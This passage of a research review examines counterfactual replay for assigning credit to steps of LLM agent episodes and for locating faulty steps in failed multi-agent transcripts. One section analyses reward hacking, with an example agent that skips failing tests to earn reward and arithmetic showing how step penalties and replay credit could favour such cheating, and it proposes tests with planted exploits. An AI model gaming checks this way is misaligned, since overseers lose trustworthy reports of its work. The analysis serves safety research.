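If replays single out one step of an episode as an exploit, a second set of replays should single out the same step. Haiyue Zhang's ALFWorld experiment shows how far this holds, because it measured each effect twice, using independent batches of continuations. It covered 172 points, four from each of 43 episodes.

### Do two batches of replays agree?

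The table compares increasingly large parts of the first batch with the whole second batch, which had 16 continuations per action.

| Continuations per action in the first batch | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Average gap between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

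The Pearson correlation is high when the two sets of numbers lie close to a straight line. The Spearman correlation is high when both batches put the points in the same order, regardless of the size of the numbers. Extra continuations raised the Pearson correlation a lot and the Spearman correlation only a little.

This can happen when a few effects are large and the rest are close to zero. Suppose one step has an effect of 0.8 in the first batch and 0.7 in the second. Five other steps have effects of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 in the first batch, and the same values in reverse order in the second. The Pearson correlation is above 0.99, because the large effect dominates it. The Spearman correlation is −0.14, because it uses only the ranks of the effects, and the five small effects are in reverse order.

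Only 3 of the 172 ALFWorld effects were individually distinguishable from zero, and the typical interval was 0.59 wide. The intervals were cautious because each combined the worst cases for five actions, but they weren't adjusted for testing 172 points. So 16 continuations per action seem enough to detect a few large effects, but not to rank the other steps.

The order was more consistent within episodes, which is where a developer would usually compare steps. The 43 episodes contain 258 pairs of points, of which 108 tied in at least one batch. Of the other 150 pairs, 103 (69%) had the same order in both batches, compared with 50% expected by chance. The median Spearman correlation within an episode was 0.6 across 29 episodes. It couldn't be computed for the other 14 because all four effects were equal in at least one batch.

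### Exact credit can still be noisy

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, explain when a ranking will be reliable. Their method, C3, assigns credit to messages in a team of language-model agents. It freezes everything the agents have written up to a certain point, has the next agent write several alternative messages, and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times after each one. The credit for a message is

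credit = average reward after this message − average reward after the other messages

Chen and colleagues call this credit exact. They mean that it is correct on average, provided the record contains everything that influences the later agents. A single estimate can still be far off. To measure the noise, they split the continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the messages in the same order. The expected agreement is

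reliability = S / (S + N)

where S is the variance of the messages' true values and N is the variance of the noise in each half. In a two-agent chain, S was 0.077 and N was 0.046, which gives 0.63. The observed figure was 0.64. In a ten-agent chain, S was only 0.003 and N was 0.098, which gives 0.03, and the observed figure was 0.01. The main reason for the drop is that it hardly mattered what the first of the ten agents wrote, so there was almost nothing to rank. Each half had two continuations per message. By the same formula, the ten-agent chain would need roughly 110 to be as reliable as the two-agent chain.

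Replay still ranked messages much better than a trained predictor. In the two-agent chain, estimates from four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations, and two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. A model trained on C3's replays to predict each message's value reached only 0.29. These figures are higher than the ALFWorld ones partly because C3 ranks alternatives at one point, while the ALFWorld figures are for ranking different steps.

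### Can a model judge replace the replays?

Haiyue Zhang also tested two scores that need no replays. For the first, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model read the episode and scored each step −1, 0 or 1. The second, *implicit credit*, measures the probability the agent assigns to its own action when it is given the episode's outcome.

The judge's scores correlated weakly with the replay effects within an episode, but better than chance (median rank correlation 0.114, 95% interval 0.027 to 0.168). For implicit credit the correlation was 0.019, indistinguishable from zero. Both comparisons used an older set of replays with only three continuations per action, and noise in the replays would lower any correlation. At the points that Haiyue Zhang later replayed with 16 continuations per action, the judge's median correlation was 0.775, but only 13 episodes had enough variation to count, and the interval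 ran from 0 to 0.775. The older replays also gave 0.775 in those episodes, so the extra continuations don't explain the higher figure. The judge's scores may also reflect something simpler than a step's effect, such as the type of action or how late it came.

A score could still be useful if it identified good places to intervene. A test on 30 failed episodes used each score to choose one of the four points in each episode. The test then took the alternative action that had succeeded most often there in the first batch of continuations, and measured how well it did in the second batch.

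| How the point was chosen | Success with the alternative | Success when repeating the original action | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.9% | 3.8% | 3.1 |
| Agent's least confident action | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Lowest implicit credit | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Lowest judge score | 10.4% | 5.4% | 5.0 |

Confidence and implicit credit were not clearly better than choosing a point at random. They gained 8.54 points, with an interval (0.6 to 20.6) that excludes zero, but the same procedure at a random point also found alternatives that worked. Their lead over the random point was only 3.33 points, with an interval (−2.1 to 13.3) that includes zero. The two scores chose the same point in 23 of the 30 episodes, so their results are not independent evidence.

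Haiyue Zhang breaks down the 8.54 points using the averages over all four points, where the alternative succeeded 7.9% of the time and the original action 4.1%:

- 2.3 points came from choosing a point where the alternative did better than average.
- 3.8 points are the gain at an average point, which needs no score.
- 2.4 points came from choosing a point where repeating the original action did worse than average.

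Only the 2.3 points reflect a better choice of where to intervene, and they too could be due to chance. The study was also small. In a simulation based on its data, 30 episodes were enough to detect a true 5-point lead for the confidence score only 46% of the time.

It is also uncertain whether using replays to choose the action helps. In this test, choosing by replay beat taking the agent's first alternative by 7.5 points (0.8 to 16.7). But with new continuations of the same 30 episodes, and every eligible point to choose from, the advantage was 0.8 points (−1.3 to 3.8).

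### TrajEvolve's training results

Haiyue Zhang's two training experiments were mostly inconclusive. In one, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for six more updates, with and without information about how each episode had ended. Both versions began by solving 77 of 128 tasks. They solved 72 and 70 after three updates, and 70 and 72 after six. In the version with that information, only 7 of 96 groups of attempts had any difference in reward, so the model had very little to learn from. The other experiment compared seven ways of assigning credit, including a coarse form of replay, but could only have detected differences of about 8 to 36 points.

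Wen and colleagues report much clearer gains for TrajEvolve, which labels steps as necessary or redundant by replaying recorded actions. It penalizes redundant steps, gives necessary steps extra credit, and edits old episodes into better training examples. Every five iterations, it takes two episodes per task and deletes their redundant steps, corrects badly formatted commands, or lets the agent continue from just before its first mistake. It then re-executes the edited episodes and trains on those that succeed.

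The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, for two sizes of Qwen2.5. GRPO and RLOO give every step of an episode the same credit, while GiGPO also compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.1 | 58.3 | 87.5 | 65.9 |
| RLOO | 74.2 | 66.7 | 81.5 | 76.0 |
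| GiGPO | 86.7 | 67.2 | 88.3 | 68.8 |
| TrajEvolve | 92.2 | 71.9 | 95.3 | 82.0 |

TrajEvolve also did best with a Llama model. In ScienceWorld, where it leaves information-gathering steps untested, its lead over GiGPO shrank to about two points.

All the trained methods ran for 150 iterations with the same settings and number of attempts per task, but they did not use the same amount of computation. An iteration of TrajEvolve took about 1.5 times as long as one of GRPO, so GRPO could have run for about 225 iterations in the same time. TrajEvolve also used about 2,000 successful episodes produced by a larger model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Wen and colleagues used these episodes to train a small classifier that labels the steps of failed episodes.

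In tests that removed parts of the method, leaving out the edited episodes hurt performance more than leaving out the extra credit for necessary steps. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from having better examples to learn from. Replay helps produce those examples by showing which steps to delete, but other edits, such as correcting a badly formatted command, don't require credit assignment.

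### Comparing messages and removing agents

C3 and a related method, CCPO, apply counterfactual credit to teams of agents. Both run the alternatives, while earlier methods by Foerster and colleagues (COMA) and by Mesnard and colleagues used learned estimates.

In the main test of C3, one agent planned the solution to a mathematics problem and another carried it out. Every method started from the same Qwen3 model and had eight rollouts per problem. C3 used its eight to compare two plans, with four solutions each, while the other methods ran the whole team eight times. C3 therefore generated 10 messages per problem and the other methods generated 16, so extra computation can't explain C3's advantage.

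Over five training runs, C3 answered 82.8% of MATH500 questions correctly. MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit, reached 74.5%, and MAPPO, which trains a predictor, reached 69.3%. On two easier benchmarks, C3 and MAGRPO were within 0.2 points of each other.

These results come from runs that limited each message to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.3 points and MAPPO by 1.2, with one trained model each. Some of the larger gain at 512 tokens may have come from learning to fit an answer into a short message. C3 also arranges its rollouts differently from the other methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its credit.

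CCPO removes an agent instead of comparing messages. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a "Thinker" that writes out its reasoning and a "Solver" that reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is

credit = reward of the pair − reward when the Solver answers alone

The Thinker earns no credit if the Solver would have succeeded without it. The same comparison can't be made for the Solver, because removing the Solver leaves no answer.

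CCPO raised MATH500 scores by 1.0 to 2.2 points for four models, compared with giving both agents the same reward. With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points, and Li, Tian and colleagues trained each model only once. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, one model's score rose from 25% to 35% and another's fell from 57.5% to 45%. The comparison used the same data and training algorithm, but CCPO used more computation because it also needed extra runs and checks of the Solver alone.

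Chen and colleagues point out that removing an agent also changes what the later agents read. The agent's credit then includes the value of receiving any message at all, and more runs don't remove this bias. The bias shifts the credit of all the agent's possible messages equally, so their ranking stays the same, but comparisons between agents can be wrong.

For comparison, Counterfactual Rollout Replay kept its advantage at equal training time, and PCCC-RL's gains came with equal access to replays.

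### Why can credit help if it ranks steps poorly?

Training uses credits to decide which actions to make more likely at each step, so it doesn't require an accurate measure of which step in an episode mattered most. Suppose an agent can choose A or B at step 3, and A deserves a credit of 0.2 and B −0.2. An error that adds 0.5 to both makes step 3 look far more important than it is. But the probabilities of A and B must sum to 1, so the agent can't make both more likely, and the added 0.5 cancels out of the update on average. The bias from removing an agent also cancels out this way when the update concerns a single agent.

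Random errors matter less in training too, since they largely average out over the thousands of decisions in an update, as in PCCC-RL.

A third possibility is that the exact placement of the credit hardly matters. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that handles retail customers' requests by looking up and changing records in a database. The researchers collected one batch of episodes per training run, distributed the credit over the steps in different ways, and made a single update with each version. They then scored each updated agent by how many of the required changes it made on new tasks.

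| Credit | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Success or failure, spread over all steps | 0.484 |
| Partial progress, spread over all steps | 0.563 |
| Partial progress, only on steps that made progress | 0.510 |
| Partial progress, on random steps | 0.513 |

Putting the credit on the steps that made progress worked no better than putting it on random steps, and spreading it evenly worked better than either. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how little their measure of progress covers. In 98% of episodes, all the measured progress came at a single step, the final change to the database. But a successful episode took five to eight tool calls, most of them lookups, and the agent has to find an order before it can exchange it. They found the same pattern on a second benchmark, where crediting progress steps scored 0.036 lower than even credit, and crediting random steps scored 0.034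 lower.

This doesn't show that replay credit is useless. The experiment covers only one update, and its credit came from changes in the database, which a lookup never causes. A fresh continuation in which the agent can't see the lookup's result could reveal the lookup's value. Still, the experiment suggests that a method can do harm by giving credit to too few steps, even if it picks the right ones. TrajEvolve partly avoids this by treating every information-gathering step as necessary.

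A useful control is to shuffle the credits among the steps of each episode. If a model learns just as well with the shuffled credits, the ranking of the steps did not cause the improvement. Wen and colleagues tested TrajEvolve without the extra credit, which shows that the credit helped but not that it had to go to the right steps.

### Could accurate credit reinforce exploits?

Chen and colleagues describe C3 as "exact for the terminal reward it is given". If a flawed checker rewards a team that didn't deserve it, C3 will still correctly estimate how much a message helped to earn that reward. Chenchen Zhang's survey includes the checker in the definition of credit, so an action's credit can change when the checker does.

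If a program tests every step of the example episode and deletes the redundant ones, only the bug fix (step 3), the two exploit steps (4 and 5) and the submission (step 8) remain. The exploit's share of the steps rises from a quarter to half. An agent trained on the shortened episode would get a clean demonstration of how to cheat. TrajEvolve would also keep steps 1, 2 and 6, because they only gather information, but it would still give extra credit to steps 4 and 5.

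Penalizing redundant steps could make this worse. Suppose another attempt repairs all ten tests honestly in 20 steps, five of them redundant. If the penalty equals the share of redundant steps, the honest attempt gets 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. The cheating attempt has one redundant step out of eight and gets 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Without the penalty both would get 1, so the penalty makes cheating score higher than honest work. Exploits may often benefit this way, since a shortcut tends to need less searching than the real work.

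The credit an exploit gets in a fresh continuation depends on how often the agent would have earned the reward without it. If the agent would have repaired the tests honestly 90% of the time, the exploit adds only 0.1 to its chance of a reward, but if it would have succeeded only 5% of the time, the exploit adds 0.95. Replay credit would therefore reinforce cheating most strongly on tasks that are too hard for the agent to do honestly.

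Accurate credit could also reduce some kinds of cheating. GRPO reinforces every action in a successful episode, including exploits that had no effect on the score, such as the abandoned edit to the build cache in the Lean run. Replay would give that edit no credit. Cheating could still rise or fall overall, depending on how many of an agent's exploits work.

These are inferences from how the methods calculate credit. The main experiments with TrajEvolve, C3 and CCPO used household tasks, shopping and mathematics problems. They measured whether agents succeeded, not whether they learned to cheat. The closest evidence comes from PCCC-RL, which lost its advantage when a fifth of the training verdicts were wrong. Those errors were not exploits that the agent could learn to repeat, so the experiment doesn't show whether more accurate credit would make an agent learn to cheat faster.

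A direct test would be to train copies of one model on tasks with planted exploits. One copy would get equal credit for every step, another would get replay credit, and a third would get the same replay credits shuffled among the steps. If the copy with replay credit began to cheat sooner than both others, the accuracy of its credit would be the likely reason. A fourth copy could get replay credit only for steps whose removal also lowers an independent measure of quality. In the example, only the bug fix would keep its credit.

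## How does this relate to finding the faulty step in multi-agent transcripts?

Most research that traces an agent's result to a single step starts from failures. It usually studies transcripts of several language-model agents working together, such as an orchestrator that plans and a web surfer that browses. *Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step that made the run fail. The task is defined counterfactually, much like the removal effect, but few systems for it run the counterfactual.

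### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a method can identify the faulty step in a failed run and the agent that acted at that step. The faulty step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Suppose a team of agents misreads a date at step 9 and reports a wrong answer at step 20. Correcting either step would have made the run succeed, so step 9 is the faulty one.

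The benchmark has 184 failed transcripts: 126 short ones averaging about 9 steps and 58 long ones averaging about 52. Several annotators read the transcripts independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The first methods showed a language model the whole transcript at once, or one step at a time until it flagged an error. *CausalFlow* reports that the best overall accuracy in naming the right step was 14.2%.

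*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) collected later results and compared them with rules that ignore the transcript's content. The table gives the percentage of transcripts in which each method identified the labelled step. Its figures come from that paper and two others, *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

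| Method | Short transcripts | Long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| First, middle or last step, whichever is best | 15.9 | 12.1 |
| One fixed step number, whichever is best | 26.0 | 13.4 |
| Best original result, 2025 | 25.4 | 8.6 |
| AgenTracer | 42.9 | 20.7 |
| RAFFLES | 51.6 | 27.6 |
| CHIEF | – | 29.3 |
| TrajDebug | 48.4 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46.0 | 39.3 |

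By late 2026, the best methods found the labelled step in about half of the short transcripts and in 30% to 40% of the long ones. The last two rows seem to be based on only 63 short and 28 long transcripts, and the long ones averaged 29 steps instead of 52. With 28 transcripts, the margin of error on 39.3% is about 18 percentage points. The set-up also affects the scores. AgenTracer scored 42.9% when it was given the correct answer to the task and 37.3% when it wasn't. When Qi and colleagues ran CHIEF themselves, it found 19.0% of the faulty steps in the long transcripts, not 29.3%.

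Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the faulty step. In the long transcripts, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. Faulty steps are even harder to find in longer runs. Qi and colleagues tested seven models on failed coding runs of about 120 steps. When prompted directly, the models found 7% to 17% of the faulty steps, while the system Qi and colleagues built found 24%.

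### How good are the labels?

Some of these errors may be due to the labels. *DoVer* includes a second review of 29 Who&When transcripts, and the reviewers considered the label uncertain in 14 of them, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had tried several plans in one run, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, one orchestrator told the web surfer to click on a control that didn't exist, and the web surfer clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

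Failed runs also contain many mistakes that don't decide the outcome. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. One error in each run was critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the others, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% stayed in place without affecting anything. A reader who spots a mistake therefore also has to predict whether the agents would have recovered from it.

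A replay could settle such questions, but most systems don't use one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite AgentLocate as an example. It defines the faulty step by what correcting that step would change, but has a model reason about the correction from the transcript. RAFFLES also works offline, without replaying the run.

A model's internal activations may contain more information about the faulty step than its answers do. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small models as they processed Who&When transcripts. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found 47.6% of the faulty steps in the short transcripts, while the model's own answers identified 12.7%. However, the classifiers learned from labelled transcripts, so they may have learned partly where the labels tend to fall. In the short transcripts, always naming the second step is right about 26%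 of the time.

### Breaking a success and repairing a failure

Replay is harder to use on a failure than on a success. Many different disturbances will remove a reward, which is why half the steps in the example episode look necessary.

Suppose the example agent had fixed the bug incorrectly, left the test configuration alone and got a reward of 0. Removing the bad fix doesn't show whether it caused the failure, because the run fails with or without it. To show that the fix was the faulty step, the researcher has to replace it with one that works. If the model that proposes replacements can't fix the bug either, the replay fails again and the step is wrongly cleared. If each proposal at the true faulty step has a 30% chance of working, three independent proposals will all fail about 34% of the time, and the method will miss the cause.

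As with removals, a successful replay is more informative than a failed one. If a replacement makes a failed run succeed, the run was still repairable at that point. A failed replay may only mean that the replacement was poor.

Actions the agent shouldn't have taken are an exception. If an agent issued a refund that nobody was owed, deleting the refund from a recorded-action replay may be enough to make the final state correct. This doesn't work when the agent forgot to do something, because there is no action to delete.

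Methods that execute corrections also limit them, because a replacement first message containing the full solution would repair almost any failed run and make step 1 the earliest correctable step. AgenTracer calls for a small correction that doesn't give away the solution, and *CausalFlow* favors the successful replacement that changes the fewest words.

### Methods that execute the change

Zhang and colleagues built AgenTracer to produce training labels. It labels as faulty the first step whose repair makes the run succeed, so the search tends to stop too early if agents sometimes succeed by luck. If the faulty step is step 10 and each of the nine earlier replays has a 5% chance of succeeding anyway, the search will stop before step 10 in 37% of runs.

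For its other labels, AgenTracer starts from a successful run, corrupts one action and continues the run from there. If the run now fails, the corrupted step is labeled as the faulty one. Breaking a successful run is easier than repairing a failed one, but a re-run may also fail for reasons unrelated to the corruption. The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labels from six multi-agent frameworks. Zhang and colleagues used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model that reads transcripts without replaying anything. When they gave its diagnoses to existing multi-agent systems, performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%.

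*Who&When Pro* (2026) applies fault injection on a larger scale. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects one failure, and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 labelled failures from 26 benchmarks. The exact replay is meant to keep the steps before the fault unchanged, since regenerating the whole run could alter them. But these runs were on course to succeed until the fault, while natural failures often contain several mistakes, so a model that does well on injected faults may do worse on natural ones.

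*DoVer* tries to repair natural failures by editing a plan or message. A model first splits the transcript wherever the agents made a new plan, then proposes a faulty step for each part. The edits fixed 18% of failed runs on one set of tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems attempted by different agents.

*DoVer* counts a hypothesis as refuted only if the agents carried out the edit and still failed. If the web surfer can't follow the new instruction, the result is inconclusive. This is a sensible way to handle poor replacements, but the method confirmed or refuted only 30% to 60% of its hypotheses. *DoVer* also found that several edits could each rescue the same run, so a single label would have been arbitrary.

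*CausalFlow* gives a step a responsibility score of 1 if any of three proposed replacements leads to success, and 0 otherwise. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but it re-executed only the programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, including all the mathematics repairs, a model predicted that the replacement would work. On the programming tasks, asking the model to refine its answer repaired 80% of failures, compared with 41% for *CausalFlow*, though with larger edits, so fixing the result apparently does not always require finding the faulty step.

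*REFLECT* (2026) uses replay to improve the diagnosis. A model names a suspect step and writes a patch for it, and a replay tests the patch. If the result changes from failure to success, the model uses that as evidence for its final answer. On four benchmarks, *REFLECT* located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that the patch is a repair message in the agent's conversation. This message may help by giving the agent useful information, even if the suspect step wasn't the original mistake.

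### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif found that you can often identify the faulty step without reading the transcript, by always picking the last step. They collected failed runs from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers and the final state of a database determines whether it succeeded. On three sets of these runs, this rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

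The rule does well because of how the researchers defined the labels. At every point in a failed run, they checked by replay whether the task's reference actions could still produce the correct database. If an agent's action made that impossible, they labeled that action the decisive step. The check requires no language model. In a larger collection of 596 failures, it confirmed a decisive step in only 66 (11%). These were 56 of the 154 airline failures and 10 of the 442 shop failures.

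In the rest, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, for instance by transferring the customer to a human. The researchers then label the step where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. When they kept only failures with a confirmed step, the best position rule was right 44% of the time and random guessing 43%, although this comparison used only 38 runs.

A judge model can also score low because its prompt doesn't explain what the label means. On one set of runs, a judge picked the labelled step 41% of the time, while the last-step rule picked it 88% of the time. The judge's score rose to 85% when the prompt explained that giving up counts as the decisive step.

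Although only 66 cases were confirmed, the other 530 failures could still contain a faulty step in Who&When's sense. An agent that transferred the customer might have succeeded if it had continued, so giving up could well be a correctable error. The replay check finds when failure became unavoidable, while Who&When defines the faulty step as the earliest one that could usefully be corrected. A wrong booking that the agent could still have cancelled might therefore be the faulty step under Who&When's definition but not under the replay check.

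The share of failures with a confirmed step also depends heavily on the setting. It was 87% for telecom tasks in a newer version of the benchmark and 8% for coding tasks. The coding figure rose to 52% when the researchers counted a run as lost as soon as the reference patch no longer applied.

On Who&When itself, a step's position explains less of a method's accuracy. A rule that always names the second step matches the best originally reported result on the short transcripts, but RAFFLES and AgenTracer do much better. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best position rule, which is easy to calculate.

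### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

ReplayRCA, the benchmark by Canale and Soulis, uses no labels. It scores a diagnosing model by how much replacing a single action, at a step the model chooses, raises the agent's success rate above that of a placebo replay.

They tested 13 models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is mostly unresolved. Every model failed to repair the same five transcripts, some of which probably contained several independent mistakes.

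This way of scoring accepts more than one answer. In one run, the agent failed because its e-mail to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the e-mail at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five, compared with none for the placebo. If these small samples are accurate, step 34 would be the correct answer under Who&When's definition because it comes first, and the nine models would be marked wrong even though their repair succeeded more often.

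The last-step rule also loses much of its advantage. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. The model could still choose the action, and in some runs the only problem was a single missing action at the end.

To see whether human labels would have ranked the models differently, Canale and Soulis treated the step that most other models chose as if it were the human label. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this consensus most often (87% of the time) but ranked eighth at repairing runs. Across the 13 models, agreement with the consensus and success at repairing runs had a rank correlation of 0.43.

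That is only weak evidence that the two abilities differ. With 13 models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.43 runs from roughly −0.16 to 0.79. The repair ranking is also noisy, because rankings from two random halves of the failures had an average correlation of only 0.47. The consensus step was often a good place to intervene, with an average repair of +48.1 points, compared with +30.5 for other steps.

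A model's diagnosis of the same failure can also vary between runs. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step in 74% of them, and its score on a single failure changed by 21 points on average. A developer who wants to understand one failure should therefore ask for several diagnoses and replay each one.

### What can the two lines of work borrow from each other?

Naagarajan and Streif check when success became impossible. Researchers who study rewards could instead run the checker after every step, as if the agent had submitted there, to find when the reward first became available. In the example episode, the checker would reject the project after steps 1 to 4 and accept it from step 5, when the agent skipped the failing tests. This takes eight runs of the checker and no model calls, but it identifies only the last step needed for the reward. If the agent had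 skipped the tests first and fixed the bug afterwards, the method would identify the honest fix.

A researcher could also adapt fault injection to create test cases for counterfactual replay. They could replay an honest run that failed, insert an exploit, and keep the result if the reward rises from 0 to 1. The inserted step would then have a known effect in a recorded-action replay.

Position rules would be a useful comparison here too. A rule such as "name the last edit before the final test run" would find the skipped tests in the example. If replay can't beat such a rule on a collection of exploits, it is of little added use for finding them, though it could still confirm that the reward depended on the step.

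Failure attribution could, in turn, make more use of methods for interacting steps. When either of two mistakes would ruin a run by itself, *CausalFlow* would score both steps 0. Replacing steps in pairs would find them, but each pair needs two good replacements, so a researcher is more likely to miss the cause than when removing pairs from a successful run.

Who&When's rule of choosing the earliest step doesn't carry over to rewards. In the example, the rule would pick the honest bug fix, because that is the earliest step whose removal loses the reward. Rewards often depend on several steps at once, so exact agreement with one labelled step is also a poor measure. A measure that compares sets of steps, such as F1, fits better.

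Failure attribution also starts with information that an investigator of exploits lacks. The model is told that the run failed, and in AgenTracer it is also given the correct solution. A run with a successful exploit has a reward of 1, which gives no sign of a problem. Canale and Soulis tested how much such knowledge might matter by having models monitor runs in progress, without knowing how they would end. The model could replace one action, just before an irreversible step. On the same failed runs, GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score was +45.2 when it diagnosed them afterwards and +30.6 when it monitored them live. Three other models showed no clear difference. The live version also hid the later steps, so the drop can't be attributed only to not knowing that the run would fail.
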